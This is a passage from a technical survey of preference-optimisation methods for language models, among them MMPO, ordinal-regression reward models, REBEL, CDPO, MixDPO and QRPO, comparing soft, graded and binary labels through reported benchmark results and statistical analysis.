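| D and E | 1 | 62% | 0.5 |
| E and F | 6 | 95% | 3.0 |
| D and F | 7 | 97% | 3.5 |
| F and G | 0 | 50% | 0 |

DPO could not use the tie between F and G, but here the tie trains the policy to keep their implicit rewards equal. The targets are softer than DPO's, but they may not produce a softer policy. At β = 0.1, for example, an implicit reward gap of 0.5 makes D 148 times as likely relative to E as it was under the reference model.

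Kim and colleagues tested MMPO on UltraFeedback, with gaps from GPT-4's scores, and on the Stanford Human Preferences data, with gaps from Reddit votes. These are the MT-Bench scores, out of 10:

| Model | Source of the gaps | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | GPT-4 scores | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B | GPT-4 scores | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 scores | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B | Reddit votes | 5.13 | 5.57 |
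| Gemma 7B | Reddit votes | 6.49 | 7.23 |

MMPO scored higher every time, by a small margin with GPT-4's scores and a large one with Reddit votes. On the Reddit data, DPO lowered the 7B model's score below the 6.84 it had before alignment. Votes are noisy, and DPO treats a one-vote difference the same as a hundred-vote difference.

When Kim and colleagues lowered DPO's target probability by the same amount for every pair in UltraFeedback, the 7B model scored 7.12, below ordinary DPO. This suggests that MMPO's benefit comes from matching each target to the quality gap between the two responses. In the third pass through the data, DPO's MT-Bench score fell while MMPO's improved. DPO's implicit reward gaps on held-out pairs also rose sharply, while MMPO's stayed moderate.

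### Ordinal regression

Soft targets require a number for each grade, such as "much better", and developers have usually chosen these numbers by hand. For Llama 2, Meta tried subtracting a margin of 3, 2, 1 or 0 from the reward gap, depending on the grade. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, which has the same effect as including a pair three times, twice or once. With either method, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so the grade affects how strongly training widens the gap but doesn't set a size at which it stops.

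Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the numbers from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. They assume that a set of thresholds divides the line of possible reward gaps into one interval per grade. If s is the reward gap between two responses, the probability that a person's label lies above a threshold ζ is

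$$P(\text{label above } \zeta) = \sigma(s - \zeta).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model if the only threshold is at zero. If there are several thresholds, the probability of a grade is the difference between the cumulative probabilities at its two edges.

Suppose there are five grades, with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and response A has a reward 2 points higher than B's.

1. The label is "much better" if it lies above 3. The probability is σ(2 − 3) = 0.27.
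2. The label is at least "slightly better" if it lies above 1. The probability is σ(2 − 1) = 0.73.
3. The probability of exactly "slightly better" is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46.

The next table gives the probability of every grade for this gap and two others.

| Label for A against B | Gap of 0 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
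| About equal | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Slightly worse | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Much worse | 0.05 | 0.01 | less than 0.01 |

Training maximizes the probability of the observed labels. "Slightly better" is most probable at a gap of 2, the middle of its interval, so training on a pair with that label moves the gap toward 2 and no further. "Much better" becomes more probable as the gap grows, so training widens the gap without limit, as it does for a win in DPO. The "much better" label also covers both a gap of 4 and a gap of 100.

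The thresholds and the reward model have to be learned together. If every training pair already falls in the right interval, doubling all the rewards and thresholds lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the loss then has no finite minimum, so they add a penalty on large thresholds. They recommend making the thresholds symmetric, so that "A is slightly better than B" means the same as "B is slightly worse than A". The symmetric version had a better average than the asymmetric one in 10 of 12 tests.

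Those 12 tests covered three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two sets of graded human comparisons (HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3) and two benchmarks for reward models. Symmetric ordinal regression had the best average in seven tests, a second ordinal loss in one, and a hand-set adjustment in four. Symmetric regression sometimes led by a wide margin, as with Llama 3.1 8B trained on HelpSteer2, where it scored 84.3 per cent on RewardBench and the best hand-set method scored 80.2. With Mistral 7B trained on HelpSteer3, the hand-set method of multiplying the loss won by 75.6 to 74.9. Each result comes from one training run, so the evidence for learned thresholds is only moderate.

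Afsharrad and colleagues also compared their reward model with a plain Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench. Their model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for the Bradley-Terry model, and the average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The drop in the gap overstates the improvement, because the penalty on thresholds also keeps all the rewards small, and a model with smaller rewards makes smaller errors even if it is no less confident in them.

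A reward model with thresholds can predict the grade. On 448 new HelpSteer2 pairs, the prediction was exactly right 29.7 per cent of the time and within one grade 72.5 per cent. Adding thresholds afterwards to models trained with hand-set adjustments gave at most 16.1 and 48.7 per cent. However, Afsharrad and colleagues fitted those thresholds on the pairs the models had trained on, where reward gaps are probably larger than on new pairs, so thresholds fitted on pairs the models had not seen might have done better.

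Replacing the reward gap s with the gap in implicit rewards gives a version of DPO for graded comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues write out this loss but leave testing it to future work.

### Squared error on the gap

The most direct way to use a numerical gap is to regress on it. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, start from the squared error for a single response, the loss that point-wise DPO uses for continuous labels. To remove Z(x), they take two responses to the same prompt and subtract:

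$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\right)^2.$$

This loss is closely related to DRO's. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the differences between the true and implicit rewards of the two responses. DRO subtracts a learned level V from each difference and squares the results. If V could take its best value for this one prompt, the average of $e_1$ and $e_2$, the two squares would add up to

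$$(e_1 - V)^2 + (e_2 - V)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 - e_2)^2,$$

which is half of REBEL's loss. A second response thus does the job of DRO's extra network.

In each round of REBEL, the current policy generates one response to each prompt, and a second response comes from the same policy or from a dataset. A reward model scores both, and the policy trains on the difference between the scores. The new policy then becomes the reference model for the next round. Gao and colleagues prove that fitting the score differences perfectly gives the ideal policy for that round.

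Soft targets and squared error lead to the same reward gap on a single pair, but they weight pairs differently when the network can't fit them all. Suppose the implicit reward gap is 3 points too small on two pairs.

| Current gap | Target gap | Push from soft targets | Push from squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.61 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.02 | 6 |

Training on soft targets mainly corrects the pair in the wrong order and has little effect on the other, because probabilities of 98 and 99.9 per cent are nearly the same. Squared error penalises the two shortfalls equally. This gives developers a reason to prefer it when they need to measure very large improvements accurately, such as the correction of a dangerous drug dose. However, with squared error, one mistaken label that is far too large can outweigh many accurate ones.

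### Asking what an improvement is worth

A reward gap used in this way is only as good as its source. REBEL's gaps usually come from a reward model, which has often been trained on plain comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows that such comparisons can't always identify the best model. Their method, cardinal direct preference optimisation (CDPO), uses the same squared error with gaps that people state themselves.

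Annotators can record how much better one response is in dollars. They see two responses, pick the better one and enter the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. Economists have long used such willingness-to-pay questions to measure how strongly people want something. The amounts are comparable across topics, so a $5 improvement to a medical answer counts five times as much as a $1 improvement to an email. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough of these amounts, choosing the model with the highest average reward always gives the developer's favourite feasible model. The proof assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent.

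Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers who had done labelling for language models, made more than 25,000 judgements. The response pairs came from Chatbot Arena and a dataset by Anthropic. The annotators reported that naming an amount made each item take roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, so that people who named larger amounts wouldn't count for more, and published the result as CardinalPrefs.

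One pair with a high value, 6.34 after this adjustment, contained a full answer to a question about data structures and a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a value of 0.13, both responses explained what a nuclear family is, and the better one was more formal and informative. The values make sense in clear cases but are less certain in ordinary ones, because each training pair had only one annotator, and annotators agreed with one another only about 67 per cent of the time on a small separate set.

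Whitfill and Slocum offer two further checks, but neither is strong. First, they found that the payments cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution and took this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But that model's assumption is about noise in repeated judgements of one pair, not about how gaps vary from pair to pair. Second, they trained one model with CDPO and another with DPO, and compared the implicit reward gaps with payments for new pairs. CDPO's squared error was 56 per cent smaller, but CDPO is trained to reduce this error, while DPO is trained only on the order of the responses and never fits the payment scale. They rescaled the payments to match the spread of rewards from Bradley-Terry models, but DPO's gaps need not have that spread when training ends. It would have been fairer to multiply DPO's gaps by the best single constant before measuring the error.

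### Three experiments with CDPO

**Choosing between two models.** Preferences between whole models are hard to collect because a person might need to use the models for weeks to form one. Whitfill and Slocum simplified the task by using models that differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, an annotator compared the two responses and named a payment. The annotator then said which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO each used the annotator's labels to choose a mixture of the two models, and a method succeeded if it gave more weight to the model the annotator preferred.

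CDPO succeeded in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3 per cent. The difference of 7 percentage points had a standard error of 1.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The methods chose differently in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that CDPO alone was right in 32 of these, DPO alone was right in 4, and the annotator had no preference in the other 12.

This is the most direct evidence that stated gaps help with trade-offs between prompts. But Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, and choosing a design this way tends to exaggerate its effect. Annotators who have just priced three improvements may also compare the totals when asked for an overall choice, which would favour CDPO.

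**Simulated judgements.** In the next experiment, Whitfill and Slocum replaced human judges with a reward model, which scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. They gave CDPO the difference between the two scores and DPO only the order. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each method and used the reward model to score new responses. The average gain in reward over the model before training was about 50 per cent higher with CDPO. CDPO achieved a higher reward after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000, and its advantage was greatest on pairs with large gaps between the scores.

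The result shows that the squared error makes good use of accurate gaps. It doesn't show how much people's estimates would help, because the simulated gaps had no noise and the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the test.

**Real payments.** The last experiment repeated the training with CardinalPrefs. The first five rows of the table give the share of held-out pairs on which each model favoured the annotator's preferred response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference and judged whether it concerned substance or style.

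| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard, wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results follow the pattern Whitfill and Slocum predicted. CDPO gets no more pairs right overall, but it does better on those with high payments and 11 points worse on style. They correctly describe the last row as 55 per cent more wins, but both models lost the great majority of their contests with GPT-4. The held-out results are also weak in absolute terms, since both models scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing on differences of substance.

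These numbers depend heavily on β, which was 0.1 in the table. With β = 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred response on 65 per cent of pairs and DPO on 50. With β = 0.25, both did so on 34 per cent, far worse than guessing. CDPO always did at least as well as DPO on the three measures that Whitfill and Slocum repeated, which gives the method some support. But changing β affected the results much more than the choice of method did in the main test, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error. On benchmarks with objectively correct answers, the two methods performed almost equally well.

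Annotators did not actually pay the amounts they stated in CardinalPrefs. Whitfill and Slocum cite studies that found hypothetical and real payments broadly similar, but those studies concerned other goods. An annotator pricing an answer to someone else's medical question has nothing at stake and may not know how harmful a mistake would be. The experiments are good evidence for recording how much an improvement matters, but much weaker evidence that stated payments are the best way to do it.

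### What small gaps can still teach

Instead of giving more weight to pairs with large gaps, a developer could drop the pairs with small ones. Kim and colleagues tried this with DPO on the Gemma 7B model. On the Reddit data, keeping only pairs whose responses were more than five votes apart raised the MT-Bench score from 6.49 to 7.08, close to the 7.23 that MMPO reached with all the pairs. On UltraFeedback, dropping pairs made DPO worse at every threshold they tried.

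One UltraFeedback result also shows how much such scores can vary. Removing only the tied pairs, 6 per cent of the data, cut DPO's score from 7.40 to 6.93, a drop more than three times MMPO's lead over DPO on the same data. Ties contain no information about which response is better, so a drop that large is hard to explain except by variation between training runs.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that pairs of responses with similar scores are useful with a different loss. About half the pairs in UltraFeedback have a score gap below 1. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs at a time, results got worse as the gaps got smaller. One possible reason is that DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they are very similar. Supervised fine-tuning on the better response can't do this, and if two responses are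 almost equally good, imitating either does little harm.

Their method, MixDPO, has two stages.

1. Sort the pairs by score gap and train with DPO, from the largest gaps down to 0.5.
2. Take the pairs with gaps below 0.5, about 7,400 in UltraFeedback, and fine-tune on the preferred response in each.

The table compares it with DPO and SelectiveDPO, an earlier method that uses its own measure of difficulty to drop difficult pairs. All three started from the same Llama 3 8B model, and GPT-4.1 was the judge.

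| Method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

MixDPO did much better on AlpacaEval 2 but clearly worse on Arena-Hard. Pang and colleagues also kept the DPO stage the same and varied only what followed. Fine-tuning on the close pairs gave a better length-corrected win rate than discarding them, so the gain didn't come only from the sorting.

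Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered the length-corrected win rate from 14.4 to 6.5 per cent, and raising it to 1.5 lowered the rate to 3.8 per cent, about where the model had started. The closest tenth of the pairs were useful for fine-tuning, but treating half the dataset in this way removed nearly all the benefit of alignment. A developer would have to find the right threshold for each dataset.

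MixDPO also doesn't take into account how high the scores are, so it would imitate the preferred response in a pair scored 2 and 2 as much as in a pair scored 9 and 9. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) use both the level of the scores and the gap between them in *DPL*. Their loss has one term for imitating the preferred response, one for the comparison and one for making the rejected response less likely, and the scores determine which terms apply. On UltraFeedback's 1-to-10 scale, they count 7 or more as acceptable and less than 4 as unacceptable.

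| Pair | Scores | Imitate the better response | Learn from the comparison | Push down the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | 9, 8 | yes | no | no |
| D and F | 9, 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| F and G | 2, 2 | no | no | yes |

Nath and colleagues' method addresses the case in which DPO trains a model away from a good answer because a slightly better one was preferred. They report better results than with KTO and two methods that need no reference model, although they set the weights by judgement after a limited search. Their method needs the quality level of each response as well as a graded comparison.

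## Binary against continuous labels in experiments

Scores take more effort to collect than thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, and they bring problems with the rating scale that binary labels don't have. A developer choosing between them needs to know how much the extra detail improves the trained model. Statistical theory answers this clearly for simple estimates, but the evidence from experiments with language models is less clear because most change the loss or the data along with the label type.

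### The cost of rounding a score

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, and a developer rounds each one to good or bad, so that a share p of the answers counts as good. The developer wants to estimate how much some feature, such as citing a source, improves an answer. If the effect is small, each rounded label is worth only a fraction of an unrounded score:

$$\frac{\varphi(c)^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

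Here c is the cut-off, in standard deviations from the average score, and φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at that point. If the cut-off is the median, the fraction is 2/π, or about 64 per cent. The fraction is the same for a comparison of two nearly equal answers, which also keeps only a sign. The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned about this loss in *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983).

The loss grows as the split becomes less even.

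| Share of answers labelled good | Information kept | Binary labels needed to match 1,000 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1,570 |
| 80% | 49% | 2,040 |
| 90% | 34% | 2,920 |
| 95% | 22% | 4,470 |

If answers that cite a source score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average, a developer needs about 200 answers of each kind for the difference to be twice its standard error. If the developer converts the scores to binary labels by splitting them at the median, the number rises to about 315 of each kind, and with a 90–10 split it rises to about 585. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot that satisfies most of its users are therefore much less informative than scores for the same answers.

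When a continuous score is reduced to a binary label, most of the information is lost in going from five values to two. A scale with five equally common values keeps about 90 per cent of the information in a continuous score, and one with three keeps 79 per cent. A developer who already has scores from 0 to 4 would therefore gain little from finer ones, but would lose nearly 30 per cent of the remaining information by reducing them to two values. When collecting new labels, thumbs up or down can still be the better choice if an annotator can give at least 1.6 of them in the time one score takes.

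### When rounding does no harm

These figures assume that scores are normally distributed. A few wildly wrong scores have a large effect on an average or a squared error, and rounding limits that effect. For scores that follow the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, a label rounded at the median is worth two unrounded scores. A loss that limits the influence of outliers would bring a similar benefit without rounding.

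Rounding ratings to binary labels can also help when the steps of a scale are uneven. Squared error treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, even if the first separates dangerous answers from harmless ones and the second separates good style from excellent style. With binary labels, a developer has to trust only one boundary. Ordinal regression also handles uneven steps but discards less information, because it learns their spacing and keeps their order.

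The strongest case for a binary label is a real threshold. Programming has one, since a program either works or doesn't, but tests may not measure it accurately enough to justify a binary label. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, by Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, therefore uses the share of tests passed instead of an all-or-nothing label for problems from the programming site LeetCode. Some of the tests covered cases that the problem statement had left open, and required an arbitrary result. A sound program could pass 99 per cent of the tests and fail one of these, and a binary label would then give it a zero.

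### Thumbs against pairs in the ULMA experiments

Cai and colleagues tested point-wise DPO and ULMA on Vicuna 7B, an open chatbot built from Llama 2. They trained every method for one pass through the data with β = 0.1, updating only a small set of added parameters, and repeated each run three times. They used four datasets:

- HH, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, converted to binary labels.
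- Golden HH, the same data with GPT-4's answers in place of the preferred ones.
- QA-feedback, in which people had marked and corrected errors in a model's answers to factual questions. The faulty answers counted as bad and the corrected ones as good.
- The red-team transcripts, with their scores from 0 to 4.

GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with reference answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that the model won or tied, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The measure is harmlessness on every dataset except QA-feedback, where it is helpfulness. Unlikelihood combines fine-tuning on good answers with reversed fine-tuning on bad ones. Point-wise RLHF trains a reward model on labels for individual answers, then uses reinforcement learning.

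| Method | HH | Golden HH | QA-feedback | Red-team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | 0.76 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.08 | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.74 ± 0.04 |
| RLHF, pairs | 0.80 ± 0.06 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | – |
| RLHF, point-wise | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.92 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| DPO | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.04 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | – |
| Point-wise DPO | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.90 ± 0.02 |
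| ULMA | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |

The first three datasets allow six comparisons between pairs and binary labels, three with RLHF and three with DPO. The largest difference is 0.03, and the intervals overlap in all six. These comparisons are a fair test of the loss, but they provide little evidence about real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, because the binary labels came from the same pairs. PRO also did about as well with binary labels made from pairs as with the pairs themselves.

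Cai and colleagues write that point-wise DPO was comparable to DPO or slightly worse on HH and Golden HH, and slightly better on QA-feedback. The table shows the opposite order on all three, perhaps because it counts ties as successes. Their breakdown of the results, in per cent, follows.

| Dataset | DPO: won | DPO: tied | Point-wise DPO: won | Point-wise DPO: tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 56 | 28 | 55 | 32 |
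| Golden HH | 49 | 46 | 47 | 49 |
| QA-feedback | 48 | 28 | 49 | 26 |

The ranking in the text comes from counting only outright wins. The order of the two methods depends on how the reader treats ties, so the experiments give no reason to prefer either.

ULMA had the highest score on every dataset, though its interval often overlaps with that of the next-best method. Part of its success may come from imitation alone. Supervised fine-tuning on only the good answers reached 0.86 on HH and 0.97 on Golden HH, about the same as point-wise DPO trained on both good and bad answers. The bad answers mattered more on QA-feedback, where fine-tuning reached only 0.66. This may be because the good and bad answers there differ mainly in a few facts, so a model trained only on the corrected version doesn't learn which error to avoid.

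Cai and colleagues also report that ULMA gained more than the other methods from the better answers in Golden HH. This holds for perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, which fell from 15.34 to 12.03 for ULMA. It does not hold for harmlessness, which rose by 0.08 for ULMA, compared with 0.11 for DPO and 0.13 for RLHF. ULMA's harmlessness score started higher and had less room to improve.

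### What the red-team scores added

The red-team transcripts are the only data in these experiments with more than two label values. Point-wise DPO scored 0.90 on them, and DPO could not use them, which supports the claim that single scores are useful when no pairs exist. However, point-wise DPO won 24 per cent of the contests, tied 66 per cent and lost 10 per cent, so the score of 0.90 mostly means that its answers were no worse than the reference answers.

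These results don't show whether five steps are better than two, because Cai and colleagues used the red-team scores only as continuous labels. To test this directly, a developer could round the same scores to good or bad and train a second model on them, keeping everything else the same where possible. The result might depend on the cut-off the developer chose.

ULMA's loss for the transcripts has a binary element, since it adds fine-tuning on the failed attacks to the squared error on all the scores. Cai and colleagues varied the weight of the fine-tuning term. ULMA did worse when the weight was 0, which leaves only the squared error, or 0.1. It improved as the weight grew and stopped improving at about 1. Separating the failed attacks from the rest and imitating them therefore improved on regression over all five score levels alone. This doesn't show that binary labels are better than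 scores, because the successful version used both.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Experiments on different datasets can't show which kind of label is better, since the responses and annotators differ as well. HelpSteer2-Preference avoids this problem because its graded comparisons cover the same responses as HelpSteer2's ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of label, using regression for the ratings and a Bradley-Terry loss for the comparisons.

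The best rating model and the best comparison model scored within a point of each other on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better response. The best comparison model gave more weight to strong preferences, so both models used information about how much better one response was than another. Training on the ratings first and then on the comparisons worked better than training on either alone, and the final model reached 94.1 per cent. The two kinds of label seem to contain partly different information, even about the same responses.

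Neither model used binary ratings. In the closest test of rounding on this dataset, Jung and colleagues trained a model with BCO on rounded helpfulness scores, and it beat DPO. About 38 per cent of the responses counted as good, a split that keeps about 62 per cent of the information by the formula for normal scores. But the two methods have different losses, and no BCO run used the full scores, so the result shows only that rounded scores can compete with pairs.

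### Continuous labels that taught weak preferences

A continuous label can contain less useful information than its decimals suggest. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) found an example when they trained a model on continuous pairwise labels from an AI judge. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, was given two responses and asked which was better. The label was the probability it assigned to each response, such as 0.577 for one and 0.422 for the other.

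A reward model that fits a label of 0.577 exactly gives the two responses rewards that differ by only 0.31. In this example, both responses helped the user do something unethical, so there was little reason to prefer either. The margin was at the 60th percentile of all the labels, so most were weaker. As a result, the reward model learned very weak preferences. On human comparisons about helpfulness, it assigned an average probability of 0.508 to the response people preferred.

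Yang and colleagues then rounded every label to 0 or 1 and trained again. They compared both versions with their own method, RLCD, which creates pairs by asking a model for a good response and a bad one. GPT-4 judged 1,000 examples for each test. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each version won against RLCD.

| Test | Continuous labels | Rounded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, on harmful prompts | 15.2 | 14.7 |
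| Helpfulness, on harmful prompts | 29.0 | 27.3 |
| Helpfulness, on ordinary prompts | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| Story outlines | 21.5 | 28.7 |

Rounding made almost no difference to the first three results and improved the fourth by 7 points. That improvement is too large to attribute to the choice of test examples, but it could come from variation between training runs. The comparison is also indirect, since the two versions were never tested against each other.

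The judge's poor accuracy was probably a bigger problem than the format of its labels. On harmlessness, the reward model trained on continuous labels agreed with people only 35.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Rounding the labels to binary keeps the order of every pair, so it would strengthen the wrong preferences as well as the right ones. Weak preferences are also easy to strengthen without rounding, by lowering β.

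In MMPO, soft labels that varied with the difference between GPT-4's scores for the two responses did slightly better than binary labels. If a judge's labels are all close to 0.5 regardless of the responses, the extra precision of soft labels adds little information.

### One reward model, three kinds of label

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* comes closer to a controlled experiment, because every training method used scores from the same reward model, ArmoRM. DPO and SimPO used only which response in a pair had the higher score. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. REBEL used the difference between the two scores, and QRPO used each response's rank among the reference model's responses.

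The researchers trained 225 models with each method, starting from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion. For each combination of model and chat dataset, they tried each method with nine settings of β and the learning rate, and six ways of preparing the data. Some of the preparations used the dataset's own responses, and others used new ones from the model. On UltraFeedback's original responses, DPO and SimPO used the dataset's labels instead of ArmoRM's, but most of the best models came from newly generated responses. The table shows the selected models' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

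| Method | What it learns from | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| DPO | order | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | order | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | score gap | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| QRPO | rank of each response | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

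QRPO had the highest score, or tied for it, in every column. It beat DPO by 10.4 points for Llama on UltraFeedback and led by 0 to 3 points in the other columns. But SimPO, which uses the same preference order as DPO, also beat DPO by 7.6 points for Llama on UltraFeedback. Changing only the loss therefore had almost as large an effect as changing both the loss and the label, as QRPO does. REBEL, which received more information than DPO, did worse than DPO in three columns and led by only 0.1 points in the fourth.

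The programming experiment used 2,641 training problems from LeetCode. The Llama model wrote 20 solutions to each problem, and the researchers grouped these into 10 random pairs. Each solution's score was the share of tests it passed, so it measured quality directly, without a reward model.

| Method | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20.9 ± 0.5% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 18.8 ± 1.1% |
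| SimPO | 22.3 ± 1.4% |
| REBEL | 26.1 ± 1.8% |
| DPO | 30.2 ± 1.4% |
| QRPO | 32.7 ± 1.0% |

QRPO again came first with a gain of 11.8 points, but DPO gained 9.3 even though it learned only which of two programs had passed more tests. The margins come from repeated evaluation on only about 110 problems, so a different selection of problems could change the 2.5-point lead.

Fine-tuning on correct solutions lowered the score, and imitation also did harm in some of the chat experiments. Fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's preferred responses lowered Llama's win rate from 18.1 to 9.8 per cent and Mistral's from 27.2 to 13.4. Fine-tuning on Magpie-Air, whose responses came from a stronger model, raised Llama's win rate to 23.0 per cent. When a label is made from a pair, "good" means only that the response was better than the other one in the pair. If the model can already write something better than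 both, imitating the preferred one makes it worse. This is a risk for ULMA, which imitates every response labelled good.

### QRPO's labels were sometimes binary

QRPO came first on Magpie-Air, at 50.6 per cent, but the QRPO team used a single reference response there, which makes every rank either 0 or 1. Because the labels had only two values, the results on this dataset aren't evidence for fine-grained labels. With three reference responses, as on UltraFeedback, the label has four possible values, and with twenty, as on LeetCode, it has 21.

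This makes the team's experiment on the number of reference responses the best available test of label detail. The experiment made the labels finer while keeping the training responses, the reward model and the loss the same. Finer labels helped when the training responses came from the reference model itself, but made little difference when they came from a stronger model, whose responses mostly rank close to 1.

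QRPO's binary label still differs from a score that a developer has rounded at a fixed cut-off. A response at the 90th percentile gets a 1 nine times out of ten, and a response at the 60th gets one six times out of ten. Averaging these labels over many similar examples recovers the ranks. With a fixed cut-off at the median, both responses would always get a 1, so averaging could not distinguish them. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from real users fall between these two cases, because users have different thresholds.

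### Why the score gaps didn't help REBEL

REBEL's results are hard to reconcile with those of CDPO. Both methods use the same squared error on reward gaps, but CDPO gained about 50 per cent more reward than DPO in Whitfill and Slocum's simulated experiment. The QRPO paper also reports practically no difference between DPO and REBEL for a Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback prompts. After correction for length, the average reward rose from 0.1348 to 0.1465 with DPO and to 0.1466 with REBEL.

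Noise in the scores can't explain the contradiction, because in both experiments the reward model that supplied the labels also measured the result. The strength of the penalty, β, is a more likely cause. REBEL's target for the gap in log-probability ratios is the score gap divided by β, so β has to suit the scale of the scores. ArmoRM's scores cover a narrow range. Training with DPO raised Llama's average on Magpie-Air by only about 0.04. The next table shows what a score gap of that size means for each β the team tried in the chat experiments. The last column assumes the better response has 200 tokens and accounts for the whole gap in log-probability ratios.

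| β | Target gap in log-probability ratios | Average change in each token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 2% more likely |
| 0.0001 | 400 | 7.4 times as likely |
| 0.000001 | 40,000 | e²⁰⁰ times as likely |

The first target is cautious, the second is extreme and the third is impossible. A value such as 0.001, which would make each token about 22 per cent more likely, falls between the settings. With an impossible target, REBEL never gets close enough to the target for the push on a pair to weaken, so it loses its main advantage over DPO, a definite end point. DPO's three values of β were only about a factor of three apart.

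The team had some reason to choose these values, since Gao and colleagues had used them for REBEL in a similar experiment. The explanation is also less convincing for LeetCode, where the scores ran from 0 to 1 and the values of β included 0.01. With that β, a difference of half the tests gave a target of 50, which is large but reasonable, yet REBEL still finished 4 points behind DPO.

The choice of pairs may also have mattered. Each pair in Magpie-Air consists of the best and worst of five responses, and one method of generating new pairs took the best and worst of six. This selection removes many close pairs. If nearly all the remaining gaps are large, their exact size adds less information beyond the order of the responses, so DPO loses less by ignoring it. Some runs used random pairs, however, so this can't be the whole explanation either.

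The QRPO team also tested REBEL in a reduced form, running it for one round instead of several. This was reasonable because it gave all four methods the same data and budget. But the result covers only one round of regression on score gaps, so developers can learn little from it about the repeated version.

### Scores and the length of answers

Response length is another way to compare what models learn from different labels. Preference training often produces longer answers, because people and AI judges tend to favour them. The QRPO team took the best Llama model from each method on Magpie-Air and measured whether longer responses to the same prompt had higher implicit rewards. Longer responses did have higher implicit rewards with DPO and SimPO, but not with REBEL or QRPO. The link was as strong for SimPO as for DPO, even though SimPO's responses were shorter on average.

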